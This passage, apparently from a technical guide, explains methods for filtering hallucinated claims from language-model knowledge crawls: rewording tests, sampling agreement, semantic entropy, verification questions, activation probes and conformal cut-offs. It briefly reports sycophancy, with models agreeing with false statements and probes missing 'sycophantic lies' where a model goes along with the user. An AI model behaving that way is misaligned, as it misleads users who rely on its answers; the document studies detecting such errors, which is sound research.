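| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Whether the answer depends on one phrasing | Whether a stable answer comes from recall or a heuristic |
| Reverse the question | Whether the model can retrieve the connection from the other side | That a fact is missing, if the model fails |
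| Swap in an invented name | Whether clues in the name are enough to produce the answer | Whether the model also knows the fact about the real person |
| Supply the text that leads up to the fact | That the model has probably stored the fact, if it succeeds | That it has not, if it fails |

A rewording test works best when the instructions and examples stay the same, so that only the question changes. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. Individual answers can still change, so the investigator should compare results claim by claim.

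A reversed question needs a single correct answer. "Who was born in Everett?" has thousands, so a model can answer correctly without naming Vannevar Bush. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but make guessing easier. With four equally plausible options, a model that scores 85% recognises about 80% of the answers, by the formula for k.

Invented names should keep the clues a model might use, such as apparent nationality and sex. Several names are better than one, because any single answer may be due to chance. If the answer disappears or changes with the invented names, the original answer probably depended on something the model had stored about the person. If it stays the same, the investigator can ask for something the name does not suggest, such as the town of birth instead of the country.

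The last test requires a passage that was probably in the training data and that doesn't mention the answer earlier, so it is impractical for many claims from a crawl, particularly those about subjects without a Wikipedia article. It can also be expensive, as Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of questions at about $500 for each leading model.

None of these tests shows that a claim is true. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it however the question is worded, give a consistent answer when the question is reversed, and complete the source text. The results are most useful for deciding what to do about a wrong or missing answer. If the model fails an ordinary question but can complete the source text, asking again with reasoning turned on may retrieve the fact. If it fails both, looking the fact up is more likely to help.

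## Filtering by what the model says when asked again

To filter the claims in a large crawl, an investigator can score each one by repeating or rewording a question and comparing the model's new answers with the original claim. These methods need only the model's text, or in one case the probability of a single word, so they work with commercial models whose internal states are secret.

These filters rely on the observation, described in *HalluScan* (2026), that correct answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones when a model answers the same question repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

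### Agreement across repeated samples

In SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, the investigator keeps the original answer and sends the same prompt several more times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A judge then compares each claim in the original with each new answer. The judge can be a language model or a smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple version of the score is

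agreement = new answers that support the claim / all new answers

If nine of ten new answers also say that Vannevar Bush was born in Everett, the claim scores 0.9.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question N times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Everett" and "He was born in Everett" belong together. "Massachusetts" belongs in another group, because being born in Everett implies being born in Massachusetts but not the reverse.
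3. Divide the size of each group by N to get its share p, and calculate

H = −Σ p · ln p

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, then

H = −(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. High entropy suggests the model may be making up the answer, so the investigator has to negate the entropy to use it as a filter score.

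*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) explains that the grouping step keeps differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. But the entropy describes the whole question, so in the example, the answer that came up seven times and the one that came up once both have an entropy of 0.80. The investigator therefore also needs to know the size of each claim's group.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) includes a version for single claims that has the same problem. This version sorts 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy across those three groups. The table applies the formula to some possible results.

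| Support | Neither | Contradict | Agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 24 | 0 | 4% | 0.17 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0% | 0 |

A claim gets the same entropy whether every new answer contradicts it or every new answer supports it. A filter for single claims should therefore first check whether the new answers agree with the claim.

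Repeated sampling is expensive for long texts. Saeed and Razniewski generated each LLMpedia article only once. The project cost about $3,500, and they note that repeats would multiply the largest part of that cost. Ten more versions of every article would have cost roughly $35,000.

### How stable recalled claims are

Hu and colleagues sent the same request about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The 52 shorter answers contained 1,116 triples, but only 79 distinct ones. If the answers had all listed the same facts in the same words, there would have been about 21 distinct triples. The average overlap between answers was 0.67, and each distinct triple appeared in 14 of the 52 answers on average. Given these totals, at most 39 of the 79 triples could have appeared in more than half of the answers. A majority filter would therefore drop at least 40, although some would be paraphrases of triples that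 it kept.

Whole crawls vary more. For their ten crawls about ancient Babylon, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entities that two runs shared by the number found in either run. This overlap averaged 0.33, so two runs of typical size had about half of their entities in common. The overlap was 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the quarter with the most Wikidata statements. The runs used the least random setting, so deliberate randomness did not cause the variation. Ten runs with a more random setting had almost the same average overlap, 0.32.

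Results for individual subjects ranged from stable to erratic. Seven of the ten runs gave exactly the same ten triples about the goddess Ereshkigal. For King Hammurabi, one run gave 14 triples and another gave 40, including those 14. Two runs each gave seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from the Epic of Gilgamesh, and the other eight gave none.

Exact comparison understates the overlap between runs. One run contained 1,060 entities that another seemed to lack, but 152 of them had a close match under a different name. When Giordano and Razniewski included close matches, an average of 58.3% of a run's entities had a match in another run.

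They then tried ensembling, which here meant combining three runs and keeping only the entities that appeared in all of them. Three such combinations contained 564, 671 and 689 entities, compared with about 1,670 in a single run. The average share of entities with a close match in another combination rose to 75%. The more stable list took three times as many runs to produce and contained well under half as many entities.

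For the version they published, Giordano and Razniewski kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs, which left about as many triples as an average run produced. They did not check whether the triples were true, so the results can't show whether ensembling improves precision.

For filtering, repeating the request about each subject makes more sense than repeating the whole crawl. A second crawl may never reach a subject, and if it doesn't, the absence of the original claims from its results is not evidence against them.

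### Asking for a confidence rating

The filter that takes the least compute has the model rate its own confidence as it writes, without further requests. *OpenHalDet* (2026) points out that this works only if the ratings are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims rated 0.8 are correct. Hu and colleagues suggested dropping claims with low ratings as one way to make GPTKB more precise.

Saeed and Razniewski tested a related idea with GPT-5-mini. In some articles, the model had to put a confidence mark between 0.75 and 1 next to every linked name, and the program discarded links with lower marks. In others, the model first wrote a fact sheet about the subject, listing only facts with a confidence of at least 0.75. The table shows the results for minimal reasoning, with 500 articles per setting.

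| Fact sheet | Confidence marks | Decided precision | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 94.7% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 94.5% | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | 96.2% | 3.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.3% | 2.9% |

Using both measures raised decided precision from 94.7% to 96.3%. Among the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, the share contradicted therefore fell by about 30%. Generating the articles cost about 33% more, or about $850 per million articles. Saeed and Razniewski decided against using either measure for their full crawl.

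Almost all the improvement came from the fact sheet. The marks changed precision by 0.2 points or less, which could easily be chance. But the marks were ratings of the linked names rather than the statements about them, and discarding a link removes a possible subject from the crawl while leaving the article's claims in place. So the test is only weak evidence against rating individual claims.

The fact sheet also halved the share of unverifiable claims. The model may have made up fewer details, or it may have kept to well-documented facts, which would improve the score but reduce coverage.

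### Asking whether a claim is true

Another method is to show the model the claim and ask whether it is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues described this approach in 2022. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the investigator can ask several times and count the answers.

Models tend to accept the claims they are shown. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ten times whether the research supported each one. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, GPT-5 mini was 80% accurate in mid-2025. Its answers to the same question were 86.8% consistent on average, and all ten were correct for 72.9% of the hypotheses. But it recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses.

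These figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored almost as well as the model. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that the researchers corrected the 80% for guessing and arrived at 60%. That correction assumes that a guess is right half the time. If a guess is right 76% of the time, the same formula gives about 16%. Research hypotheses are harder to judge than birthplaces, so the numbers may not apply to simple facts, but they show that a model can give consistent answers because it tends to agree with the statements it is given.

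*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested older models on simpler facts. Each model paraphrased true sentences and then changed one key word to make a false version, for example changing "Scottish" to "Irish" in a sentence about the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation.

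| Model | False sentences detected directly | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% |

With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged about 11% of the true sentences. Suppose we apply a filter with the same error rates to the earlier example, where 300 of the 400 claims are true and the domain has 500 facts. The filter would remove about 58 false claims and 34 true ones, raising precision from 75% to 86% and lowering coverage from 60% to 53%.

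Real fabrications may be harder to detect than these planted ones. When Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed word and asked the model to fill the gap, it chose the planted word 3.17% of the time. That is about four times the rate expected by chance, which they consider evidence that the planted errors resemble real ones. But it also means that the model would not have made most of the planted errors in that test.

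Detection of false sentences was better for popular subjects than for obscure ones. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80% of false sentences about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. Stronger models also accept too many unsupported claims, as Claude Opus 4.8 did without search in Zheng and colleagues' test.

### Separate verification questions

Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, uses open questions to avoid this tendency to agree. The model writes an answer and then a list of questions that would check its claims. To check the claim that Bush was born in Everett, for example, the question would be "Where was Vannevar Bush born?" The model answers each question in a new prompt that leaves out the original answer, so that it can't copy from it. It then revises the original answer wherever the new answers differ.

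Davidson and colleagues' experiments support using open questions, because their retrained models could accept both the old and the new version of a fact when asked to confirm it.

Giordano and Razniewski report that Parović, Li and Du used Chain-of-Verification in 2025 to build domain-specific knowledge graphs. A question used to check a claim should run in the same direction as the claim. GPT-4.1 usually failed Ghosh and colleagues' reversed questions about marriages, so a filter based on such questions would discard many true claims.

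### Agreement between different models

A model trained by another developer is less likely to make the same arbitrary guess. The investigator can ask several models the same question and score a claim by the share of models whose answers agree with it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a variant that compares how similar one model's answers are to each other with how similar answers are across models. A model that keeps giving the same answer while the others give different ones may be repeating an error.

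Agreement is stronger evidence of recall when there are many plausible answers. Two models that each make up a birthday at random will match about once in 365 attempts, but two models guessing a nationality from a Swedish-sounding name will probably both answer "Swedish".

LLMpedia provides some indirect evidence. Saeed and Razniewski compared a separate sample of subjects for each model with the subjects that all three models had written about.

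| Model | True rate, shared subjects | True rate, separate sample | Decided precision, shared | Decided precision, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

True rates were 8 to 15 points higher for the shared subjects, but decided precision was only about one point higher. Wikipedia had articles on 94% of the shared subjects and 71–72% of the others, so much of the difference may arise because the models share subjects that Wikipedia covers well. The comparison also covers only whether the models include the same subjects, and they could still disagree about the facts.

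Filtering by this kind of agreement would be very strict, because the three sets of articles share so few subjects. Asking every model directly about the same subjects would avoid dropping those that one crawl happened to miss.

### Answers that change from day to day

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its article *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports many reliable answers and "a handful of cases" of clear inconsistency. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It says that several of them, asked when England last won a major football trophy, gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

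These changes don't show that recall is unstable, because at least one chatbot had access to recent information. On 4 August, Gemini miscalculated how many migrants had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of the year. It started from a total published for 1 August, which it could hardly have learned in training. In another trial in 2026, Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes corrected themselves days later and often cited Full Fact's articles. Developers can also update a model between two questions. To test memory, an investigator should therefore collect all the samples from one fixed version of the model with search turned off.

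Asking on several days would at least have raised doubts about the football answers, but it might not have exposed an outdated figure for asylum support. Gemini and Claude both sometimes gave the weekly rate as £8.86, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. If someone had compared the two models on a day when both gave the old rate, their agreement would have counted as evidence for a false claim.

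### Errors that the model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer in repeated samples. In its tests, larger models made inconsistent errors far less often than smaller models, but made self-consistent errors at least as often. All four types of detection method performed poorly on self-consistent errors.

A model can learn a misconception or an outdated figure from its training text and repeat it as reliably as a fact. It can also apply the same heuristic every time, as GPT-2 XL did when it gave consistent answers about invented people. In both cases, agreement is high and semantic entropy is close to zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes semantic entropy as a way to detect only confabulations, which are hallucinations where the model's answers vary arbitrarily.

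Asking again may therefore remove a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in 100 answers, and a larger one makes 10 of each. A filter that catches 80% of the inconsistent errors and none of the self-consistent ones would remove 24 of the small model's 40 errors (60%) and 8 of the larger model's 20 (40%).

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and drop a true but obscure fact because the model mentions it only once. The published Babylon collection includes only triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs, so it excludes the seven triples about the Celestial Bull, which appeared in two. Overlap between runs is lowest for obscure entities, so a strict agreement filter will remove many of the facts that make a crawl more useful than an ordinary encyclopedia.

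*Too Consistent to Detect* reports that self-consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model can help detect them. The paper's detector uses the second model's internal states and performed much better on these errors in three model families. An investigator without access to internal states can still compare the two models' answers. But models trained on the same web pages can learn the same mistakes, and a weaker second model may not have stored an obscure fact that the first has.

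For rarely mentioned facts, it helps to distinguish answers that omit the fact from answers that contradict it. If nine of ten new answers about a town leave out the year its bridge opened, the investigator can ask for the year directly, ten times. The claim should score high if most of the answers match and low if the years vary. This takes more queries, and the prompt should still allow "I don't know".

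Neither remedy shows how many consistent errors remain. To estimate that, the investigator needs to check a random sample of the highest-scoring claims against an outside reference. If 9 of 300 claims with perfect agreement are false, the error rate among such claims is about 3%, and raising the agreement cut-off cannot reduce it.

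## Filtering by the model's internal states

Filters that ask a model the same question repeatedly miss errors that it makes every time. If the model's parameters are public, an investigator can also examine its internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a claim. Several research groups have found that these numbers help separate true claims from false ones, but the groups disagree about whether the numbers reflect truth or only whether the model is drawing on stored information.

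### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list and predicts something about the text, in this case whether a claim is true. Training a probe takes five steps and doesn't change the model.

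1. Collect claims, writing any triples out as sentences, such as "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett".
2. Label each claim true or false using a reference.
3. Run each claim through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token. A common choice is a middle layer and the claim's last token, since by then the model has processed the whole claim.
4. Fit the classifier to the activations and labels.
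5. Test it on claims from a domain that the training claims did not cover.

The output of a linear probe is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Fitting the probe, usually by logistic regression, means choosing w and b so that p is close to 1 for the true training claims and close to 0 for the false ones. For example, p is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.12 when it is −2. The investigator can use p as the filter score. Scoring a claim takes one pass through the model, whereas agreement filters need several new answers.

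Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested a probe called SAPLMA on 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". SAPLMA was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

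Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model, where guessing would give 50%. With OPT-6.7B, a Facebook model from 2022, accuracy was 71% using the 20th of 32 layers but 64% using the last. It also varied by topic, from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. A classifier trained on BERT's representations of the same sentences reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences can't explain much of the result. A model's own fabrications may be harder to detect than the false sentences in this test or the errors that Kadotani and colleagues planted.

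In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues described Contrast-Consistent Search, a way to find truth-related patterns without labels. It presents the model with affirming and denying versions of each statement and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions opposite scores. According to Azaria and Mitchell, the method was only about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly, and it needed examples from the same topic as the test.

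Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a very simple linear probe works. Its weights are the average activations of true statements minus the average activations of false ones:

w = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that this probe matched a trained classifier. Marks and Tegmark also found that altering activations along this direction affected the model's output, which suggests that the network uses the information. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that such probes transferred to some other factual domains.

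In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer. A probe checking the birthplace in "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts, in 1890" should therefore read the activations at "Everett" rather than at the end of the sentence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also describes the information as concentrated in specific tokens and in the middle layers. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers from a model, which provided early evidence that probes could improve accuracy.

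### Transfer to new domains

Recent probes often do very well on data like their training data. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence with "Berlin". Linear probes did almost as well as small neural networks. These facts are so well known, though, that the result is weak evidence of how probes would do on obscure ones. On medical hallucinations, probes in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) scored between 0.767 and 0.863. Probes using 500 random neurons from a layer did at least as well as probes using the whole layer, so the information seems to be spread across the network.

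Results on unfamiliar data are less consistent. The study of medical questions that describes Marks and Tegmark's probe found that negation and a change of text collection both caused failures, while switching between formal and informal language did little harm. It also cites work by Obeso and colleagues in which probes trained on long texts transferred to short answers, but not the other way around. Someone filtering both articles and triples might therefore do better to train on the articles.

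*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model goes along with the user. One probe trained on another kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the domains did well on every dataset, so one direction can work across many domains, but finding it may require labels from all of them. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found varied training data to be the key to transfer.

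### Correct answers that the model rarely generates

A probe can also score answers that the model did not give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this to test whether models have stored more facts than they state. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured

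K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

On average, K was 40% higher for a linear probe than for the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

In one question, Gemma had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. It usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58.

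| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "true" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

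For 9% of the questions across the three models, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. For example, Gemma never produced the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first.

These facts are hard to recover in practice. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they chose the most likely token at each step. Sampling 1,000 answers and taking the one with the highest probe score raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but a filter alone can't provide most of that gain because it can only choose from the answers the model samples.

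The Volvo example also shows that ranking the answers to one question is different from filtering a list of claims. The probe ranked the six answers perfectly, but all its scores were below 0.5, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would have dropped both correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe for ranking, mostly on questions that the model could answer, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. To use a single cut-off for the whole candidate set, an investigator needs to test the probe on claims about different subjects.

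### Does a probe detect truth or recall?

A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text. The answer is false, but it draws on something the model learned about Obama. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such an error produces internal states similar to those of correct recall. On this view, probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, so they miss errors that come from real associations.

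To test this, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They compared the answers with Wikidata, then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. To measure this dependence, they blocked the attention from the name to the later tokens and recorded how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

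Associated errors resembled correct answers. Disrupting the activations at the name or at the last token had similar effects on both, and weaker effects on unassociated errors. In layer 25, the last-token activations of associated errors overlapped with those of correct answers, while those of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

They then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama. The last row comes from a separate test with 200 answers of each kind.

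| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five new answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

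Part of the gap in detection follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classified errors as associated if they depended strongly on the name, as correct answers typically do, and put errors that depended on it less in the other group. They acknowledge this for the attention results and point to the other two interventions as independent evidence. Their last-token probe also used the last layer, although Azaria and Mitchell got better results from an earlier one. A better-placed probe might detect more of the associated errors. Even the score of 0.69 is well above chance.

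The objection still matters for filtering, even though associated errors were only 16% of Llama's errors. A filter that removed every unassociated error and kept every correct answer would leave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 wrong ones, a precision of 71%. The problem is greater for well-known people. Associated errors made up about 29% of errors in the most popular third of Cheang and colleagues' popularity scale, compared with about 1% in the least popular third.

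### Later evidence on the objection

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such associations deliberately. They trained small models on profiles of invented people in which, with probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random. As they raised ρ, linear probes and the other detectors became much worse at spotting fabrications. Because the researchers changed only the strength of the association, this is more direct evidence than comparing two groups of natural errors.

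They found a similar pattern with SimpleQA questions in two larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They grouped the answers by how often the names in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. Overlap is only a rough measure of a misleading association, since true answers also tend to appear in the same articles as their subjects.

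*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) suggests that the activations contain more information than an ordinary probe extracts. The paper studies errors on questions where the model had the necessary knowledge, as in the WACK tests. In one example, the model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. It chose Clapton, who did play with them, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

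Their method removes one keyword at a time by replacing its representation with an average one, and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the rest. Removing "Warner Bros. Records" may bring out the right answer if the original was wrong, while removing the key clue behind a right answer usually leaves the model without a clear preference. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns these changes into a score. The table compares AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B.

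| Method | Scientists, known facts | TriviaQA | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.931 |
| SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's probe) | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.612 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.708 | Not applicable |

Tong and colleagues trained the detectors on questions about scientists, then tested them in new domains with questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. SAPLMA's low scores support the objection to ordinary probes, while the high scores for keyword removal suggest that some of the errors those probes miss are detectable. But the explanation may be incomplete, because keyword removal did best on TriviaQA, where only 11% of errors came from a misleading clue in the question and 48% came from wrong stored knowledge, which the method was not designed to catch.

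The method would also be harder to use on a crawl because it needs a plausible alternative answer for each claim and many passes through the model. "Vannevar Bush was born in" contains few keywords to remove apart from the name, so the test may not be very informative.

### Keeping what a probe accepts or what documents support

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways to select data for finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The researchers had three open models of about 7 billion parameters write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms, then split the texts into claims. One method kept claims that a Wikipedia text supported, according to a checking model called MiniCheck. The other kept claims that a linear probe predicted to be true from the activations at the last token in a middle layer.

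To make the comparison fair, they kept the same number of claims under each method. They then merged the claims back into texts, finetuned the models on these texts and tested the models on new subjects. The table shows the percentage of claims in Mistral's answers that MiniCheck classified as supported.

| Training data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
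| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Model's claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's claims, supported by documents | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The probe also gave the best results for the other two models, beating the document filter by 0.1 to 7.2 percentage points. The models became more accurate after training on the texts it selected, even though these contained fewer supported claims than the texts selected using documents. One likely reason is that the probe favoured claims familiar to the model. The claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed. Training on them may teach a model to keep to what it has stored, while training on unfamiliar facts may encourage it to guess.

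The improvement reduced coverage. Before finetuning, Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims, of which about 19 were supported. After finetuning on the probe's selection, they averaged 10.5 claims, of which about eight were supported, and the model declined 29% of the requests. MiniCheck also labelled the probe's training data, did the document filtering and scored the results, so any systematic mistakes in its judgments could affect all three.

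In one case, with Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. Where documents exist, they are therefore the safer filter for an investigator who wants a list of true claims. A probe is more useful for claims that no available document settles.

### What a probe needs

The investigator needs access to the model's activations, which in practice means a model with public weights. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can train an ordinary probe on the GPT-4.1 crawl. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a workaround in which an open "observer" model reads another model's answer and the probe uses the observer's activations. Its main tests use answers based on supplied documents. When a claim comes from memory, the observer may have stored nothing about the subject, so the method becomes closer to asking a second model.

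A probe works only with the model, layer and numerical precision it was trained on. A new version of the model needs a new probe, and so does a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely.

The training labels should come from the domain the investigator wants to filter. They should cover both well-known and obscure subjects, or the probe may learn to recognise popular subjects instead of true claims. The finetuning study trained its probes on texts about 151 to 250 subjects per domain. Unverifiable claims should not be labelled false, and if the reference used to check claims is wrong, the probe will learn its mistakes.

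The investigator should set aside whole topics for the test. If claims about the same person appear in both the training and test data, the probe can do well by recognising the person. For a crawl about a country's towns, the investigator could train on claims about geography and government and test on claims about local history. If a classifier that sees only the text, like Azaria and Mitchell's BERT baseline, does just as well as the probe, the probe has probably learned little beyond wording and topic.

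Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for associated and unassociated errors. Otherwise, a high AUROC across the whole test set could hide poor performance on the best-known subjects. Someone who can't block attention inside the network can roughly estimate the difference by comparing results for popular and obscure subjects.

The probe's output also needs checking before anyone treats it as a probability. *Grounding Probes* reports an overall F-score of 0.763 for detecting hallucinations at a cut-off of 0.5, but only about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their answers. It also reports that the default cut-off was even less suitable on new data, although the probes still ranked answers from another question set well, with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943.

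## Setting the cut-off with a statistical guarantee

A filter score, whether from repeated questions or a probe, only ranks claims. The investigator still has to decide how high a claim must score to stay on the list. Raising this cut-off usually increases precision, but it lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged.

### The precision–coverage curve

In the earlier example, a domain had 500 facts and the model made 400 claims, of which 300 were true. Suppose a filter gives these results at five cut-offs.

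| Cut-off | Claims kept | True claims kept | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 330 | 284 | 86% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 240 | 96% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 150 | 147 | 98% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 49 | 98% | 10% |

Each row is one point on a curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. To draw the curve for a real candidate set, the investigator labels a random sample of claims and calculates both at every cut-off. If nobody knows how many facts the domain has, the fraction of true claims that the filter keeps can replace coverage. This rescales the horizontal axis without changing the shape of the curve.

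Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 removes only seven more false claims, along with 93 more true ones. Above 0.8, precision stays at 98% because the remaining false claims score as high as the true ones, as self-consistent errors do under an agreement filter. A filter that assigned scores at random would have 75% precision at every cut-off.

The curve is least reliable at low coverage. If only 20 sampled claims score above a cut-off, one false claim among them changes precision by five points. An investigator who picks the best-looking point on the curve will tend to pick one where precision in the sample is, by chance, higher than the true precision.

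### Conformal factuality step by step

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to attach a guarantee to the output of any predictive model. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) used it to set the cut-off for a claim filter. The method, conformal factuality, treats a whole answer as the unit, such as a biography or all the triples from a crawl about one subject.

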